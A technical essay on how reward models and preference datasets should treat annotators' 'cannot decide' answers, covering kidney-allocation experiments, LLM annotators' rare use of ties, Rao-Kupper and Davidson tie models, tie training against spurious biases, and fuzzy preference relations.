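In the first experiment, 62 people could use the coin and 60 had to choose, on the same 15 questions. The group with the coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patients, 74 for the less popular ones and 275 for the coin. Dropping the coin votes gives the more popular patients 89%, and splitting them evenly gives 77%. The forced group gave these patients 83% of its votes, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both treatments as predictions of that result. However, their test overstates the certainty because it pooled all the votes, even though answers from the same person are not independent.

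If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin votes would have gone to the popular patient in a forced choice. That would mean undecided people leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly. The same pattern in the running example would give A between 15 and 19 of the 30 undecided votes, for a preference probability between 0.60 and 0.643.

Forced choice can also make a trivial difference look decisive. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, participants overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the forced votes would infer a large reward gap between the two patients.

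The second experiment compared explanations of indecision. Each of 132 people judged 40 random pairs with the coin available, and another 132 judged the same pairs without it. Every model gives a score to each answer, $S_A$, $S_B$ and $S_0$ for undecided, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{undecided}) = \frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}+e^{S_0}}.$$

The models define the scores differently. If indecision comes from the patients being close in value, $S_A$ is the value of A minus the value of B, $S_B$ is the reverse, and $S_0$ is a fixed threshold. If indecision comes from both patients being deserving, $S_0$ rises with the value of the less deserving one. The researchers left out 26 people who never used the coin, then fitted each model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half.

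| Model: people are undecided when ... | Best for how many of 106 people | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| the patients are close in value | 29 | 43% |
| both patients are deserving | 22 | 44% |
| the patients are far apart in value | 11 | 41% |
| neither patient is deserving | 8 | 41% |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 | 39% |
| Standard logit model | 5 | 41% |
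| Small neural network | 30 | 32% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% |

The last column gives the median log-likelihoods on the test answers, converted to probabilities. These probabilities are close together, and the counts are noisy because there are only 20 test answers per person. The neural network fitted some people's answers very well but did worse than random answers for the typical person, probably because 20 training answers are too few for it.

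Closeness, which tie models assume is the cause of indecision, was the best simple explanation for more people than any other, but another explanation fitted most people better. Conflict did poorly, though the experiment tested only a crude version in which one patient has to be better on every feature for someone to choose. In Flanigan and Si's model, someone can still choose a patient who is much younger but drinks slightly more, because the reasons for that choice far outweigh the reasons against it.

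The coin may have influenced the results, because flipping it is also a fair way to choose between two deserving patients. An annotator comparing two good recipes has no such reason to abstain. The estimated importance of age, drinking and dependents was similar under all the models and in both groups. This similarity and the low average regret in the simulation both suggest that how indecision is handled affects the size of reward gaps more than their direction.

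### AI annotators

Many developers now use language models as annotators because they are cheaper than people. These models rarely select the undecided option, even when the form includes one.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the kidney task to models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. People chose the coin flip far more often than any model did. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

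Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions from the earlier experiment. The best model's accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 45% to 66%, and the models started to choose the coin. But over 60% of their undecided answers were on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since each case had one human answer and another person might have answered differently.

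Moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so it is hard to say how often a model ought to be undecided. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, used logic questions instead. A model reads people's rankings, some of them incomplete, and answers questions such as what rank an item has, whether someone prefers one option to another, or how many people do. If the rankings do not settle the question, the only correct response is that the answer cannot be determined. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open model, OSS-120B. Across question types, accuracy was much lower when the rankings left the answer open than when they settled it, and in several settings it fell almost to zero. When asked to compare two bundles of items, the models usually favoured the bundle with the best single item, even if that was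 its only item and the other bundle had 20.

Offering "not enough information" as one of several options made the models recognise more of these cases. In one task, the models had to say whether a person preferred one item to another, given only some of that person's comparisons. The option helped Gemini spot the questions that the comparisons left open, but it led Claude to choose it even when the comparisons settled the answer. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B did well on the open questions but poorly on those with an answer, because they stopped searching too early and declared the two items incomparable. An undecided answer from an AI annotator may therefore be a mistake. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so a developer should run the same kind of test on whichever model will do the judging.

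Ties between AI scores are an even less reliable sign of indecision. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 66.5% of pairs tied. When it compared the two responses directly and could answer "tie", it did so for 3.9% of pairs. When scores had tied but one response was better, the direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so the scale had produced most of the ties. *IdeaReward* (2026) reports the same pattern for research ideas, where AI judges limited to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% of pairs and reward models with continuous scores tied far less.

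Direct comparison has the opposite fault of producing too few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of arena comparisons ties, while Tang and colleagues counted 30 to 40% draws among human votes in their arena data. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses one workaround, which is to make the AI judge choose twice, with the responses in swapped order, and record a tie if the answers conflict. This doubles the number of judgments. It catches preferences weak enough for the order to reverse them, but misses cases where the judge picks the same response both times for a bad reason.

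### Does the button invite low effort?

An annotator paid per judgment can press "cannot decide" without reading either response. Survey researchers have worried about this for decades. *Personality and Survey Satisficing* cites several studies in which people with less interest in a survey's topic gave more "don't know" answers. It is unclear whether offering the option makes data worse overall, and *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* lists findings on both sides.

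Removing the undecided option forces careless annotators to pick a response without making them more careful, and their votes look like everyone else's. If ten of them vote at random, they pull the result towards an even split, whereas ten abstentions can at least be counted.

The simplest way to check whether annotators are choosing "cannot decide" without reading is to plant pairs with an obvious winner, such as by inserting a gross error into one response. Suppose two annotators are each undecided on 30% of ordinary pairs, but on 50 planted pairs one is undecided once and the other 15 times. The second annotator is probably not reading the responses. McElfresh and colleagues excluded 18 of 150 participants for failing attention checks, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. Asking for a short reason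 also helps, because "cannot decide" is then no longer the fastest way to finish the form.

When several people judge each pair, a developer can check whether annotators overuse the tie option without planting pairs with known answers. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate how often each annotator says A, B or "tie" when the right answer is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. Because the right answers are unknown at the start, they guess them from everyone's votes, estimate each annotator's habits from those guesses, and repeat both steps until the results settle. The estimates reveal annotators who avoid committing themselves, because they call ties on many pairs that have a likely winner.

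But this method assumes that each pair has one right answer. A careful annotator who is torn over pairs that colleagues decide easily would get a low reliability score, just as a lazy one would. Planted errors are a fairer test, because a gross mistake does not raise a conflict of values. Before excluding anyone for choosing "undecided" too often, a developer should check that they also fail on the pairs with planted errors.

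## Modelling indecision as a tie

After removing the careless answers, a developer still has to decide what a reward model should learn from the 30 undecided ones. The two standard tie models keep one reward per response, as Bradley-Terry does, and add one parameter that controls how common ties are. They give different reward gaps in the running example because they rest on different assumptions about what causes ties.

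### A difference too small to notice

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed that judges report a tie when the difference between two items is too small for them to perceive. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains such ties as cases where either the items do not differ in quality or the judge's perception is not sharp enough to detect the difference. Neither explanation covers a judge who is torn between conflicting merits.

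Suppose an annotator perceives the reward gap Δ plus some random noise, which follows the same logistic distribution as in Bradley-Terry. The annotator picks A if the perceived gap is above a threshold α, picks B if it is below −α, and is otherwise undecided. This gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma(\Delta-\alpha),\qquad P(B \succ A)=\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha),$$
$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha).$$

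With α at 0, ties vanish and the model is Bradley-Terry again.

In the running example, A wins 45% of the votes, and the log-odds of 0.45 are −0.201. B wins 25%, and the log-odds of 0.25 are −1.099. So Δ − α = −0.201 and −Δ − α = −1.099, which gives a reward gap of 0.449 and a threshold of 0.650. In this model, an annotator without noise would be undecided between A and B because the gap is smaller than the threshold, and all 70 decisive votes come from noise that pushed the perceived gap past the threshold in either direction.

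### Keeping the ratio of wins

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from Luce's choice axiom, a rule about choice rather than a theory of perception. The axiom holds that the relative popularity of two options should not depend on what else is available. If diners order fish twice as often as chicken, adding soup to the menu may lower both numbers but should leave fish twice as popular as chicken. For reward models, this means the ratio of votes for A to votes for B should be $e^{\Delta}$ whether or not the form has an undecided button. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. In the running example, the ratio of votes is 45/25 = 1.8, but the Rao-Kupper model gives $\Delta = 0.449$, so $e^{\Delta}$ is only 1.57.

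Davidson kept the axiom and added the requirement that the tie probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, the square root of their product. Write ν for the constant of proportionality. The only probabilities that satisfy both conditions and add up to 1 are

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu},$$

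and the same for B with the sign of Δ reversed. The running example gives Δ = log(45/25) = 0.588, exactly as if the developer had dropped the undecided answers, and ν = 30/√(45 × 25) = 0.894. (Chen and colleagues write the model with 2ν in place of ν, so their parameter would be 0.447.)

| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.449 | 0.588 |
| Tie parameter | α = 0.650 | ν = 0.894 |
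| Ties if the rewards were equal | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| A's share if everyone had to choose | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Each model has two parameters and fits the three vote shares perfectly, so the 100 judgments can't be used to tell which is right. Forced choices can, because the models make different predictions about how people vote without the button. In the kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, the more popular patients got 83% of the forced votes. Davidson's model predicts 89% and Rao-Kupper 81% when fitted to the pooled votes of the group that could flip a coin. This is only rough evidence for Rao-Kupper, because the votes come from 15 different questions, and pooling them gives extra weight to lopsided questions, on which few people used the coin. The same researchers' second experiment is more favourable to Davidson, because the most successful of the simple explanations, their "close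 in value" model, is the same as Davidson's model.

A five-point scale gives a better test of the theory that votes reflect a single reward gap plus logistic noise. The Rao-Kupper model extends to such *ordinal* feedback with another threshold for "much better". Suppose the 45 votes for A are 15 for "much better" and 30 for "slightly better", and the 25 for B are 5 and 20. The "much better" shares alone imply a reward gap of 0.605, while the total shares for A and B still give 0.449. With 100 votes, the difference could easily be due to chance, but if it persisted over thousands, the theory would be wrong. A cruder method turns the five answers into labels of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 and trains with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The average label here is 0.575, which gives a gap of only 0.302, but this depends on the developer's decision to count "slightly better" as 0.75.

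### What ties add when pairs share a parameter

Davidson's model separates whether there is a winner from which response wins if there is one. Given that there is a winner, the probability that a response wins is σ(Δ), as in plain Bradley-Terry, and only decisive votes bear on it. When a developer fits ν to a single pair, ν adjusts to match any number of ties. With 300 undecided annotators instead of 30, ν would be 8.94 and the reward gap Δ would still be 0.588.

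If ν were known, ties would show how large the gap between two responses is, but not which response is better, because the tie probability is the same for a gap of 0.588 as for −0.588. In a dataset where many pairs share one ν, a pair with more ties than usual probably has a small gap, and a pair with hardly any probably has a large one.

In this example, three pairs have the same 9-to-5 ratio of decisive votes, and a large dataset has fixed the tie parameters at the values above.

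| Votes for A, for B, undecided | Dropped | Split evenly | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63, 35, 2 | 0.588 | 0.575 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 45, 25, 30 | 0.588 | 0.405 | 0.588 | 0.449 |
| 9, 5, 86 | 0.588 | 0.080 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Dropping the undecided answers makes the three pairs look identical, although only 14 people could choose in the last one. Both tie models shrink the estimated gap between the responses in that pair to almost nothing. They also enlarge the gap in the top row, because having almost no ties is evidence that the responses are far apart. Splitting the undecided answers evenly does not enlarge it.

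With the tie parameter fixed, Davidson's estimate depends only on the totals after each tie has counted as half a win for each side, while Rao-Kupper counts each tie as a full win for both. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested these two counting rules without a tie model, along with discarding ties, on comparisons of machine-learning algorithms. Davidson's model fitted significantly worse than all three, which the paper calls unexpected. The ties there came from a rule that declares two algorithms practically equivalent, so the result may not carry over to people. Davidson's model may also have been at a disadvantage on measures of fit because predicting three outcomes is harder than predicting two.

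Human votes support the assumption that ties cluster at small gaps. Across pairs of chatbots in Chatbot Arena, Lee found a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of victory. This relationship is substantial, but it leaves much of the variation in tie rates unexplained. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that ties are so common among chatbots that earlier rankings counted them as half a win. The paper considers both tie models as more principled replacements for this rule.

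### How a tie changes the rewards in training

A reward model trains on a tied pair by minimising the negative logarithm of the tie probability. The losses are

$$\ell_{\text{RK}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)-\log(e^{2\alpha}-1),$$
$$\ell_{\text{D}}=\log\bigl(e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu\bigr)-\log\nu,$$

and their slopes are

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{RK}}}{d\Delta}=\sigma(\Delta+\alpha)-\sigma(\alpha-\Delta),\qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{D}}}{d\Delta}=\tfrac12\bigl[P(A\succ B)-P(B\succ A)\bigr].$$

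Both slopes are zero when the rewards are equal, positive when A is ahead and negative when B is ahead. Training moves the gap against the slope, so a tie always pulls the two rewards together. A label of 0.5 in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, whose slope is σ(Δ) − 0.5, has the same effect. At a gap of 2, with the tie parameters from the running example, the pull is strongest for Rao-Kupper, with a slope of 0.73, compared with 0.38 for the label of 0.5 and 0.30 for Davidson. Rao-Kupper also pushes harder on decisive votes, since the winner's lead has to exceed the threshold.

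Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what goes wrong if annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model but the developer makes them choose and then fits Bradley-Terry. They assume that undecided annotators toss a fair coin. The learned gap is then

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \theta=e^{\alpha}.$$

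The correction always has the opposite sign to Δ, so forced choice makes every gap look smaller than it is. In the running example, the true gap of 0.449 shrinks to 0.405, the same value that splitting the ties evenly gives. The error cannot exceed log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.20 at the running example's threshold and 0.96 when θ is 5.

### Experiments with tie models

Most experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO reverses the formula for the exact solution of reinforcement learning, so any change in the language model's odds of writing A rather than B implies a reward gap. This *implicit* gap is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss, but a developer can put it into a tie model's loss instead.

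Developers who use DPO commonly throw ties away. Chen and colleagues cite the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs of similar responses. To test whether this is wasteful, the researchers made ties artificially. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they drew 32 translations from a language model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO and treated the pair with the smallest implicit gap for each post as the tie. They set both tie parameters so that equally good responses would tie half the time, and did not tune them.

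Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered quality at nearly every distance from the starting model. When a tie model was used for the same pairs, quality matched that of DPO on clear pairs alone, and the language model drifted less from its starting point. However, ordinary DPO had to treat the slightly higher-scoring response in each tied pair as the winner. The experiment is therefore good evidence that false winners lower quality, but weaker evidence that a tie model works better than labelling ties as 0.5.

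Chen and colleagues also checked whether the implicit gaps could be used to tell 3,980 new clear pairs from 3,980 new tied ones. The table gives their results for β = 0.1. To decide whether a pair was a tie, they used the Rao-Kupper model in the first three rows and Davidson's in the last.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Standard deviation of the gap on tied pairs |
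|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 79.6% | 67.9% | 2.0 |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone who discards ties. A gap of 13 means odds of more than 400,000 to one, on pairs that BLEURT scored almost the same. Skywork's reward model has a milder form of the same fault, with an average probability of 0.76 on human ties.

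In the version published at NeurIPS, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add experiments in which the tie models did better than DPO in translation and mathematics. According to Chen's conference slides, the mathematics ties were random pairs of solutions to problems that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts, and the translation ties were pairs that quality metrics ranked differently. The translation ties are closer to conflicting merits than to equality, so tie models may help on average even when the ties are not true equalities. But because the metrics are all meant to measure translation quality, their rankings may differ mostly because of noise, whereas an annotator who weighs safety against usefulness faces a conflict between two different merits.

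Liu and colleagues began with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains over 160,000 forced human choices between chatbot responses. They corrected the loss for the bias in their formula and trained a very small language model. It predicted 53.3% of the human choices correctly without the correction, compared with 55.8% with θ at 2, 60.4% at 5 and 59.6% at 10. With θ at 5, a larger model beat its DPO counterpart in 55.8% of decisive comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and in 53.7% when Qwen2 was.

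It is doubtful that these gains come from a correct account of ties. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that 83.6% of the pairs have reward gaps between −0.6 and 2.94. With θ at 5, at least a fifth of the judgments on such pairs should be ties, or about 16% of the whole dataset. But when the researchers asked two AI models which pairs were equally good, Llama 3 picked 847 (0.5%) and Qwen2 picked 3,553 (2.2%). The true share may be higher, because AI judges underuse the tie option. However, the correction also trains the model toward larger reward gaps, which could have improved the results whether or not annotators have a threshold.

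Liu and colleagues then used those AI-labelled ties to compare Rao-Kupper training with DPO. The more ties the training data contained, the more often the Rao-Kupper model won, and its lead was largest when the data contained only ties. They conclude that ties improve the reward model. But the Rao-Kupper model may have won because DPO learned from arbitrary winners and got worse. In DPO the implicit reward gaps all start at zero, and a tie has no effect on a gap of zero, so Rao-Kupper training on ties alone should leave the language model unchanged.

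In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose another extension of Bradley-Terry, the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model, on the grounds that the two-outcome model struggles with inconsistent labels and frequent ties. Both teams say they lacked human-labelled ties. Arena votes contain plenty, so the obvious experiment is to train on those votes with a tie model, with ties labelled 0.5, and with ties left out, and compare the results.

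### Ties that remove bad habits

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026) describes a different use for ties, which needs no tie model. A reward model learns to value anything that tends to accompany good responses, such as length or flattery. The paper reports a proof that, under simplifying assumptions, this happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels. Its remedy is to add pairs of equal true value that differ in such irrelevant features, and to label each pair both ways or at random, which on average is the same as a label of 0.5.

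The method works because the Bradley-Terry loss penalises confident mistakes more than it rewards confident correct predictions. Suppose a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, and two equally good responses differ in length. A label favouring the longer response strengthens the model's bias towards length slightly, while a label favouring the shorter one weakens it by more. Over many such pairs the bias fades, but the way the model scores quality is unaffected because the two responses do not differ in quality.

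One test of this used a small language model that recommended hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's real merits. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data but only 64% when the correlation was reversed. Training with an additional 30% of ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed data to 87%, without lowering it on the original kind. Ties that differed less in those details raised accuracy on the reversed data to 77%. In a separate test on a neural network, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 decisive pairs left accuracy on reversed data at around 25%.

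Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that the gradient from a tie is proportional to tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between the rewards the model gives the two responses. A tie therefore has no effect if the rewards are already equal, and under idealised assumptions the best ties to add are those with the largest current gap. Their selection rules reduced bad habits by a similar amount to random selection, but with fewer ties. They also note that an individual tie can make matters worse, because the rest of the model readjusts when one weight changes.

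Ties with random labels weaken a bias without removing it, because the model still learns it from the original data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) therefore labels every tie against the bias, with a weight that exactly cancels it at the start of training. This requires knowing which bias to cancel, whereas random labels also weaken biases that nobody has noticed. The paper does not compare the two methods directly.

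These results help explain why ties harmed ordinary DPO in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their labels always favoured the response with the slightly higher automatic score, and a metric's biases are most likely to determine which response scores higher when the scores are that close.

### When the annotator is torn

Researchers can make sure that two hotels differ only in irrelevant details, such as street numbers. Training a reward model to treat the hotels as tied then removes any preference based on those details. An annotator who presses "cannot decide" may instead be torn between responses that differ in things that matter, such as safety. Training the model to treat those responses as tied starts to remove its preference for safety.

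The simulated annotator from the previous section gave safety a weight of 0.5 and usefulness 0.3, and was torn when A was safer by 0.6 and B more useful by 0.8. The annotator is still torn if A's safety advantage rises to 0.7. A reward model that computes a weighted sum of safety and usefulness can give the first pair equal rewards only if safety counts 1.33 times as much as usefulness, and the second pair only if it counts 1.14 times as much. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero. Decisive votes on other pairs will keep the weights above zero, but every torn answer that the developer records as a tie pulls them down, and features on which the torn pairs don't differ gain in relative importance.

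The small-improvement test shows the same problem. If an improved response A+ has a reward 2.2 higher than A's, then with the parameters from the running example, Davidson's model predicts that undecided answers fall from 30% for A against B to 17% for A+ against B, and Rao-Kupper predicts 8%. A drop of about that size is right if A and B are equally good. But if the 30 annotators are torn, most of them may stay undecided, as Messerli and Reuter's participants did between the careers of lawyer and artist. With one reward per response and one threshold for all pairs, the models cannot represent the difference between choosing between those careers and choosing between two similar law firms.

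A defender of tie models can reply that the threshold need not be the same for every prompt. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) notes that different applications need different values of the tie parameter, and a network that reads the prompt could predict a value for each one. Tang and colleagues' finding that draws depend more on the query than on the difference in ratings fits this well. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) use a similar approach for AI judges that explain how two texts differ. The probability that a judge mentions a feature, such as work experience in a cover letter, depends on how much the texts differ in it and on a baseline specific to that feature. Their general version lets the baseline vary with any measured property of the comparison.

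A separate threshold for each prompt would let the model treat a question about careers differently from one about law firms, or a question about poetry differently from one about capital cities. The model would still fail the small-improvement test, because A, B and A+ answer the same prompt and so share a threshold. If A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that annotators will be undecided between A+ and B exactly as often as between A+ and A. But annotators who are torn between A and B are undecided more often between A+ and B than between A+ and A.

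The threshold therefore has to depend on the two responses as well, and be higher when they differ in many important ways. This is easy to add to Davidson's model, which already treats whether there is a winner separately from who wins. But a network that can give every pair its own ν can fit any number of ties without changing the rewards, as happens when a developer fits the model to a single pair. The developer then loses the information that true ties give about the size of gaps and about bad habits. If all pairs share one ν, however, torn answers distort the rewards.

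Separate buttons for "equal" and "torn" can distinguish ties from indecision, if annotators use them as intended. Developers can train the rewards on the "equal" answers as ties, and use the "torn" answers only to train a separate output that predicts indecision. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning would not use that output unless the developer changed them to do so. With 45 votes for A and 25 for B, the reward gap they use would be 0.588 however many annotators were torn.

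## Modelling indecision as a fuzzy degree

Tie models assume that A is better, B is better or neither is. A fuzzy model treats "A is better" as a statement that can be partly true. A fuzzy model may suit annotators who cannot decide between a safer response and a more useful one, if the reason is that "better" has no sharp boundary.

Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An object is either in an ordinary set or outside it, but a fuzzy set has a membership function that gives each object a number from 0 to 1 for how far it belongs. Orlovski (1983), in *Problems of Decision-Making with Fuzzy Information*, gives the example of sorting objects into red, yellow and green. Red blends gradually into yellow, so some objects belong partly to both classes.

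### What a degree of 0.45 means

An annotator who says that "A is better" holds to degree 0.45 is describing how well the word "better" fits, and can give this degree even when they know everything relevant. A 45% chance that A is better instead reflects missing information. For example, an annotator who does not know which of two painkiller doses is right might give A a 45% chance, and would move to 0 or 100% after looking up the dose.

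Degrees also combine differently from probabilities. Suppose A is more accurate than B to degree 0.6 and clearer to degree 0.6. Under the usual rule, "more accurate and clearer" gets the smaller of the two degrees, here 0.6. If the two numbers were probabilities, the probability of both could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on how often accuracy and clarity go together. In fuzzy logic, the degrees of the parts alone determine the degree of the whole, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* calls truth-functionality. The modeller must still choose the rule. Multiplying the degrees gives 0.36, and another standard rule, Łukasiewicz's, gives 0.2.

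Writers on fuzzy preferences do not always distinguish degrees from probabilities. Orlovski describes the number assigned to a preference as the degree to which it is true, an expert's certainty about it, and the share of experts who voted for it. The 0.45 in the running example is a share of votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such shares behave like probabilities unless one adds assumptions, such as a fixed level of scepticism for each voter.

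### Fuzzy preference relations

A fuzzy preference relation assigns a degree to every ordered pair of options. Orlovski's version has one degree for how far A is "not worse than" B and another for how far B is not worse than A. If the 30 undecided annotators think the responses are equally good, they accept both statements, and the degrees are 0.75 and 0.55. If they cannot compare the responses, they accept neither, and the degrees are 0.45 and 0.25. In both cases, A is strictly better to degree 0.20, the difference between the two degrees. The relation therefore distinguishes indifference from incomparability, which a single reward does not. Orlovski chooses the option that the others beat to the smallest degree. A is unbeaten to degree 1 and B to degree 0.80.

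Many other authors require the two degrees to add up to 1, with 0.5 for indifference. Chiclana, Herrera-Viedma and colleagues (2009), in *Cardinal Consistency of Reciprocal Preference Relations*, note that probability theorists study the same object under another name. They also defend a consistency rule from Tetsuzo Tanino, whose *Fuzzy preference orderings in group decision making* (1984) constructs group preferences from individual ones. If $r_{AB}$ is the degree to which A is preferred to B, Tanino's rule is

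$$\frac{r_{AC}}{1-r_{AC}}=\frac{r_{AB}}{1-r_{AB}}\times\frac{r_{BC}}{1-r_{BC}}.$$

Multiplying the odds for degrees of 0.55 for A over B and 0.65 for B over C gives a degree of 0.69 for A over C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-odds, which is how reward gaps add up. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives the Bradley-Terry model from this multiplication rule. A developer who adopts fuzzy preferences that follow the rule is therefore still using the Bradley-Terry model, but calling its probabilities "degrees".

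It also can't represent an annotator who can't compare two responses. Chiclana and colleagues suggest using the rule to estimate comparisons an expert couldn't make. This helps complete a table, but it replaces the undecided answer with a number the expert never gave.

### Support, opposition and hesitation

Krassimir Atanassov's intuitionistic fuzzy sets, from the 1980s, can represent indecision. They assign a statement a degree of support $s$ and a degree of opposition $o$, whose sum cannot exceed 1. The *hesitation degree* is the remainder, $h = 1 - s - o$. In the running example, "A is better" has support 0.45, opposition 0.25 and hesitation 0.30.

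Wei and Zhao, in *Minimum Deviation Models for Multiple Attribute Decision Making in Intuitionistic Fuzzy Setting*, rank options by support minus opposition, and break ties in favour of the option with less hesitation. The running example has a score of 0.20, which is also the average lean of the annotators. So far the notation only renames the vote shares. (One can also read the same three numbers as bounds on a probability, from 0.45 to 0.75.)

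The extra number is more useful when each annotator reports degrees of support and opposition, because it can distinguish two kinds of indecision that a label of 0.5 would not. Someone torn between strong reasons might give support 0.45 and opposition 0.45, leaving hesitation at 0.10. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might give 0.10 and 0.10, leaving hesitation at 0.80.

But this means that the 30 undecided answers do not automatically belong under hesitation. Where they go depends on why the annotators could not decide:

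| What the 30 undecided annotators meant | Support for "A is better" | Opposition | Hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had no basis for judging | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| They were torn, half for and half against | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The responses are equally good, so "A is better" is false | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the last row, opposition exceeds support although more people prefer A than prefer B, because people can oppose "A is better" without preferring B. The developer would have to record "B is better" as a separate statement, with support 0.25 and opposition 0.75. If a form has fields only for support and opposition, and doesn't specify which of these an "equal" verdict counts as, annotators will fill it in inconsistently.

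### Combining degrees

The simplest way to combine several annotators' judgements is to average their support and opposition. If 45 annotators give (1, 0), 25 give (0, 1) and 30 give (0, 0), the average support is 0.45 and the average opposition is 0.25, as before.

The same method can combine criteria, with a weight for each. Suppose an annotator gives safety a weight of 0.5, usefulness 0.3 and brevity 0.2. "A is better" has support and opposition of (0.8, 0.1) on safety, (0.1, 0.8) on usefulness and (0.4, 0.4) on brevity. The weighted averages are 0.51 for support and 0.37 for opposition, so hesitation is only 0.12 even though safety and usefulness conflict sharply. A developer who searched for high hesitation to find torn annotators would miss this one.

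Specialists often use a different average. *On averaging operators for Atanassov's intuitionistic fuzzy sets* (2011) defines it, for weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, as

$$s=1-\prod_i(1-s_i)^{w_i},\qquad o=\prod_i o_i^{w_i}.$$

Wei and Zhao apply it to five possible investments judged on four criteria. A television company comes first with a score of 0.28, even though its rating on risk has more opposition (0.6) than support (0.2). The same company also comes first under plain weighted averages, with a score of 0.18.

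This operator is seriously flawed for comparing two responses because it favours whichever statement the developer asks about. Suppose two equally weighted annotators have opposite views, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). The combined support for "A is better" is 0.58 and the opposition is 0.28. If the developer swaps the numbers to ask about "B is better", the result is again 0.58 and 0.28, so each response appears to beat the other. The problem is worse with whole votes, because a single annotator who gives (1, 0) makes the group's support 1 and its opposition 0, whatever the other 99 think. In the running example, "A is better" and "B is better" would both be completely true. Plain averages avoid this problem.

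### From degrees to training labels

A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on one label per judgment, so a developer has to turn support, opposition and hesitation into a single number. The developer can give each side half of the hesitation. In the running example, this gives a label of 0.60, the same label as splitting the undecided answers evenly. The developer can also divide support by the sum of support and opposition, which gives 0.643, the same label as dropping the undecided answers.

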